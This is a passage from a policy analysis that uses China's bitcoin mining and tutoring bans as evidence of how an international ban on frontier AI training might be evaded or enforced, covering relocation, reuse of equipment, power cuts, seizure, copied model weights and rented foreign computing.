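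Other evidence also points to a large revival. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, published in November 2025, quotes an estimate from the data firm CryptoQuant that 15–20% of the world's mining capacity was in China. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share had passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. By then, however, American tariffs had disrupted Canaan's sales in the United States, which would raise China's share even if Chinese sales had not grown. Canaan can legally sell its machines in China, although its customers cannot legally mine with them there.

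### Could officials have missed 2.9 gigawatts?

George, Han and Salvo estimate that the ban removed a little over twice 2.9 GW of load from the four main mining provinces. To draw 2.9 GW, miners would have needed about 1.2 million addresses if their rigs were all as small as the average in Jiangsu, compared with 290 if they used mines of 10 MW each.

Larger mines are more likely, because the cheapest power is in remote places with few flats or offices to hide in. Wang, a miner in the western region of Xinjiang, told Reuters that new mining projects were under construction there. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* reports that brokers and distributors shipped notable batches of machines to mines in the region in 2025. Some of these mines may use private lines from power plants, but the plants' owners would still know about them. Hashrate Index does not break its Chinese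 figure down by province, so the share of the load in large mines is unknown. Still, power companies took only weeks to list such customers in 2021, and could presumably have done so again.

The simplest explanation is surplus electricity. Wang said that much of Xinjiang's energy could not be transmitted out of the region, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining". A power plant earns nothing from electricity it cannot sell, so it gains from almost any price a miner offers. Beijing banned mining partly to save energy, which is a weak argument to a local official whose region has more electricity than it can use.

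Spare space in data centres may also have helped miners. An employee of a mining machine manufacturer told the news agency that some cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centres, leaving a surplus of electricity and computing power. A half-empty data centre has a large grid connection, cooling and a lawful reason to run all night. The claim comes from one unnamed person, but local governments' enthusiasm for data centres is well documented. 热米娜 (2026) reports that Xinjiang's planning commission and State Grid's local subsidiary jointly issued a policy to support computing centres powered by the region's wind and solar. That subsidiary is also supposed to refuse electricity to miners, but each lawful data centre it connects is another place where they could operate.

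Local officials therefore had reasons not to look closely, though there is little direct evidence of what they knew. Harper (2025) writes in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* that favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party allowed pockets of mining to survive, but gives no examples. The state's own interest is clearer in Venezuela. The government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. A specialist quoted by Philpot says that the state itself does most of the mining and that the crackdown targets private miners on the household grid.

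Some in the industry thought Beijing was softening. Hong Kong's law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, took effect in August 2025, and Beijing was reportedly considering stablecoins backed by the yuan. These signals came too late to have started the revival, because Wang began mining in late 2024 and Canaan's Chinese sales recovered that year. They were also misleading. Liao, Xia and colleagues explain that the February 2026 notice that kept the mining ban also restricted yuan stablecoins.

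### The inspections of December 2025

In December 2025 the central government began inspecting mines in Xinjiang. An industry source told Harper that the investigation concerned operators who had promoted their mines on social media. ForkLog reported that others blamed the November news report for drawing attention to the miners. Both accounts suggest that publicity prompted the inspections, and neither mentions a new way of detecting mines.

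Early reports greatly exaggerated the effect. Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that world hashrate had fallen by 100 EH/s. These figures are hard to reconcile if the typical machine in Xinjiang was an Antminer S19, as Harper assumes. An S19 makes about 95 trillion guesses a second, so 400,000 of them would supply only 38 EH/s.

TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared the hashrates that individual mining pools reported. Two pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use, lost the most, about 200 EH/s together. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, but they have customers around the world and most soon recovered. The lasting loss was about 20 EH/s, nearly all at SpiderPool. Philpot records a fall of the same size in China's hashrate, from 145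 to 125 EH/s, between October and January.

Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off while inspectors were in the area and started again afterwards. The pool figures cannot distinguish these miners from those the inspections never affected. The inspections apparently removed only about a seventh of Chinese mining, even though the central government backed them.

China's hashrate then fell to 115 EH/s by mid-2026. Philpot attributes this to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices were also pushing miners out of business elsewhere. World hashrate fell from 1,066 to 940 EH/s over the same months, and China's share rose slightly, from 11.7% to 12.2%. If enforcement had been the main cause, China's share should have fallen.

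### What moved abroad

The bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of its guessing game so that some miner wins about once every ten minutes. When the Chinese machines stopped in 2021, the game became easier and every machine still running won more often. The ban therefore made mining more profitable in other countries just as Chinese owners were looking for somewhere to put their equipment. By early September, world hashrate had risen by as much as 55% from its July low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021).

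George and colleagues traced the move through customs records. They compared Chinese exports of mining equipment with exports of similar electronic goods, before and after the ban, to countries with and without large mining industries. Exports of mining equipment to the mining countries rose by 30% relative to the other goods, and most of the increase went to the United States. American imports of mining machines grew 58% more than imports of similar products. The increase peaked several months after the ban, which suggests that American miners were buying more machines, not just that Chinese miners were disposing of old ones.

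Electricity use then rose in the five main American bitcoin-mining states, which include Texas and Georgia. George and colleagues estimate an increase of 416 GWh a month in each state, or 2,078 GWh a month in total, equal to a constant load of about 2.8 GW. Businesses accounted for the increase, and household use did not rise. Old coal plants in these states ran for an extra 1.8 hours a day.

To find the net effect, the economists analysed Chinese provinces and American states together. In this version, monthly consumption fell by 1,692 GWh in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of the five American states. The share of the ban's effect lost to relocation was

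(5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) ≈ 31%

The same calculation for electricity from fossil fuels gives 37%. Both figures are imprecise. Using the separate estimates for the two countries instead gives a loss of 44% in electricity terms. But Fortune reported that by early September 2021 bitcoin's price had regained more than half of what it had lost since April, which would probably have drawn some mining to Texas even without the ban. The data also end in July 2023, before much of the revival in China.

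Moving was expensive and sometimes went badly. FintecDaily describes Chinese miners who agreed on electricity prices in Kazakhstan that new policies then changed overnight. In Ethiopia, power shortages at one point left miners with electricity for only about 23% of the day. Many machines sat idle, and their owners could not get them out of the buildings.

A government that only wants mining off its own grid can count relocation as a success. Relocation would not be a success under an international agreement to stop frontier training, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a developer trained it in another country. George and colleagues point out that AI data centres are harder to move than mines. Many mines are racks in shipping containers, while AI sites depend on elaborate cooling and fast network connections.

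### Equipment with a second use

Owners can also keep their equipment where it is and use it for something else. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether, stopped using miners. People who pledge some of their own ether as security now confirm transactions instead, which takes almost no computing. Miners were left with large numbers of graphics cards that they could no longer use to mine ether.

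Many Ethereum miners moved to other currencies within hours of the switch. George and colleagues found that the hashrates of several alternatives jumped immediately, while bitcoin's did not change because graphics cards cannot mine it profitably. They put the total increase at 245 trillion guesses a second, about 30% of Ethereum's 830 trillion before the switch.

This percentage is very rough because a guess takes more work in some currencies than in others. The total also includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with ASICs. The most reliable comparison is with Ethereum Classic, an older branch of Ethereum that uses nearly the same calculation. It gained 140 trillion guesses a second, so at least 17% of Ethereum's mining capacity probably moved there immediately.

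AI chips are even more adaptable. If a state bans training but allows inference, the owner of a training site can use the same chips to run models for customers, then go back to training when inspectors leave. Letting the owner keep the chips makes the ban cheaper to obey, but inspectors would have to keep checking because the owner would still have the equipment to break it.

Buildings and grid connections can change use too. Publicly listed mining companies have announced AI contracts worth more than $70 billion, according to Philpot. Their bitcoin machines are useless for AI, but a site with hundreds of megawatts of power is valuable to anyone with chips to install. If a state closes a mine and doesn't monitor the site, it may later become an AI data centre.

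### Cutting power, seizing machines, closing firms and fining tutors

| Measure | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a site's power | Every machine there | Machines, files and staff |
| Seizing the machines | Those machines, permanently | Staff, files and any money to buy more |
| Closing a tutoring company | Its classrooms, advertising and large classes | Teachers and pupils |
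| Fining a private tutor | Perhaps nothing | Everything the tutor needs for the next lesson |

Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop a large site. An AI data centre usually gets its electricity through one or a few substations, and the chips stop once engineers disconnect these and disable the batteries and backup generators. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort at a monitored site, because an operator can cut off all the chips in a facility from a single point. Four of the eight proposals they compare also include "kill switches" that would let an authority disable the chips directly.

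A power cut lasts only while somebody enforces it. American miners who switched off during the cold snap of December 2025 were running at full capacity again within four days. One of the draft agreements would therefore require inspectors to verify continuously that chips stay off. Power cuts also stop lawful work, so a government might hesitate to cut power to a data centre that serves millions of customers on the basis of a power meter alarm.

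A training run divided among many small sites can continue after a few of them close. In Parshall's example of 131 sites, inspectors would find three on average. Closing those three would remove about 2% of the computing power, so the run would stop only if evidence from them led inspectors to the other sites or persuaded the developer to give up.

Seizure does more lasting damage, especially to an AI developer. The 32,500 chips in the earlier example would cost about $1 billion at the price of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case. The developer would also struggle to replace them secretly if a registry covered all new chips. A miner can buy another machine from a dealer, and Canaan's sales suggest that many miners in China did.

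Closing tutoring companies had a lasting effect because many families never looked for a replacement. However, a private tutor who pays a fine can still teach the same pupils, because tutoring requires little more than a table and the tutor's knowledge, which officials cannot confiscate.

### What a closed training site leaves behind

The chips are the easiest thing to see and the slowest to move. The example site would have more than 4,000 servers, and the owner would have to disconnect them, transport them and reinstall them in a building with enough power and cooling. If officials cut the power but leave the servers, the owner has time to do this. In Xinjiang, Harper's source expected miners to sell their newer machines if they saw little chance of restarting.

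Developers can move model files much faster. They save copies of a model throughout training so they can resume after a hardware failure. If they keep a copy elsewhere, they can also resume after a police raid. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in under half an hour. Resuming training would require a few times as much data.

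How much a raid achieves therefore depends on when it happens. If inspectors close the example site halfway through its 90-day run, the developer still needs about 35 million chip-hours to finish. With a saved copy of the partly trained model and 5,000 chips elsewhere, that would take nearly ten months. If inspectors arrive after the run has ended, the developer already has the model, and 25 H100s have enough memory to hold its weights. Those chips would draw about 40 kilowatts, so inspectors would then be looking for a site that uses about a thousandth as much power as the one they had closed.

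Some export rules already cover model files. In January 2026, the United States announced licensing terms for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Buyers may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule lets prosecutors act if they discover a transfer, but model files can be copied without passing through customs.

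The staff also remember which methods worked and which experiments failed, so a second attempt should take less computation than the first. A former miner in Sichuan told Reuters that some of his friends had recently returned to the business, years after the ban. AI researchers could also return to their work, or take their experience abroad. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include monitoring where researchers work.

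### Computing rented from another country

A company can also train models without a data center in its own country. Its engineers can work in Beijing and send instructions to rented chips in Malaysia. A Chinese inspector would find an office of people at computers, and cutting the office's power would not stop the chips.

Since 2023 the United States has tried to close this route by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, restated this requirement in guidance dated 31 May 2026 (BIS, 2026). At the time, Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop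 running the chips they already had.

A Chinese company that rents computing from a foreign owner receives no chips, so these requirements did not clearly apply. The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Such a law would let the US government restrict AI training that engineers in China run remotely, without sending an inspector there.

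Rented computing would also weaken a purely domestic ban. If Beijing prohibited frontier training in China, it would need Malaysia or another host to stop Chinese companies from training there. The host would need to know who was renting computing from its data centres, but a customer could hide behind a front company, as the buyers in the Supermicro case allegedly did. A cloud company that discovered the deception could close the account and stop the training within minutes, but a customer with a saved copy of the model could continue with another provider.
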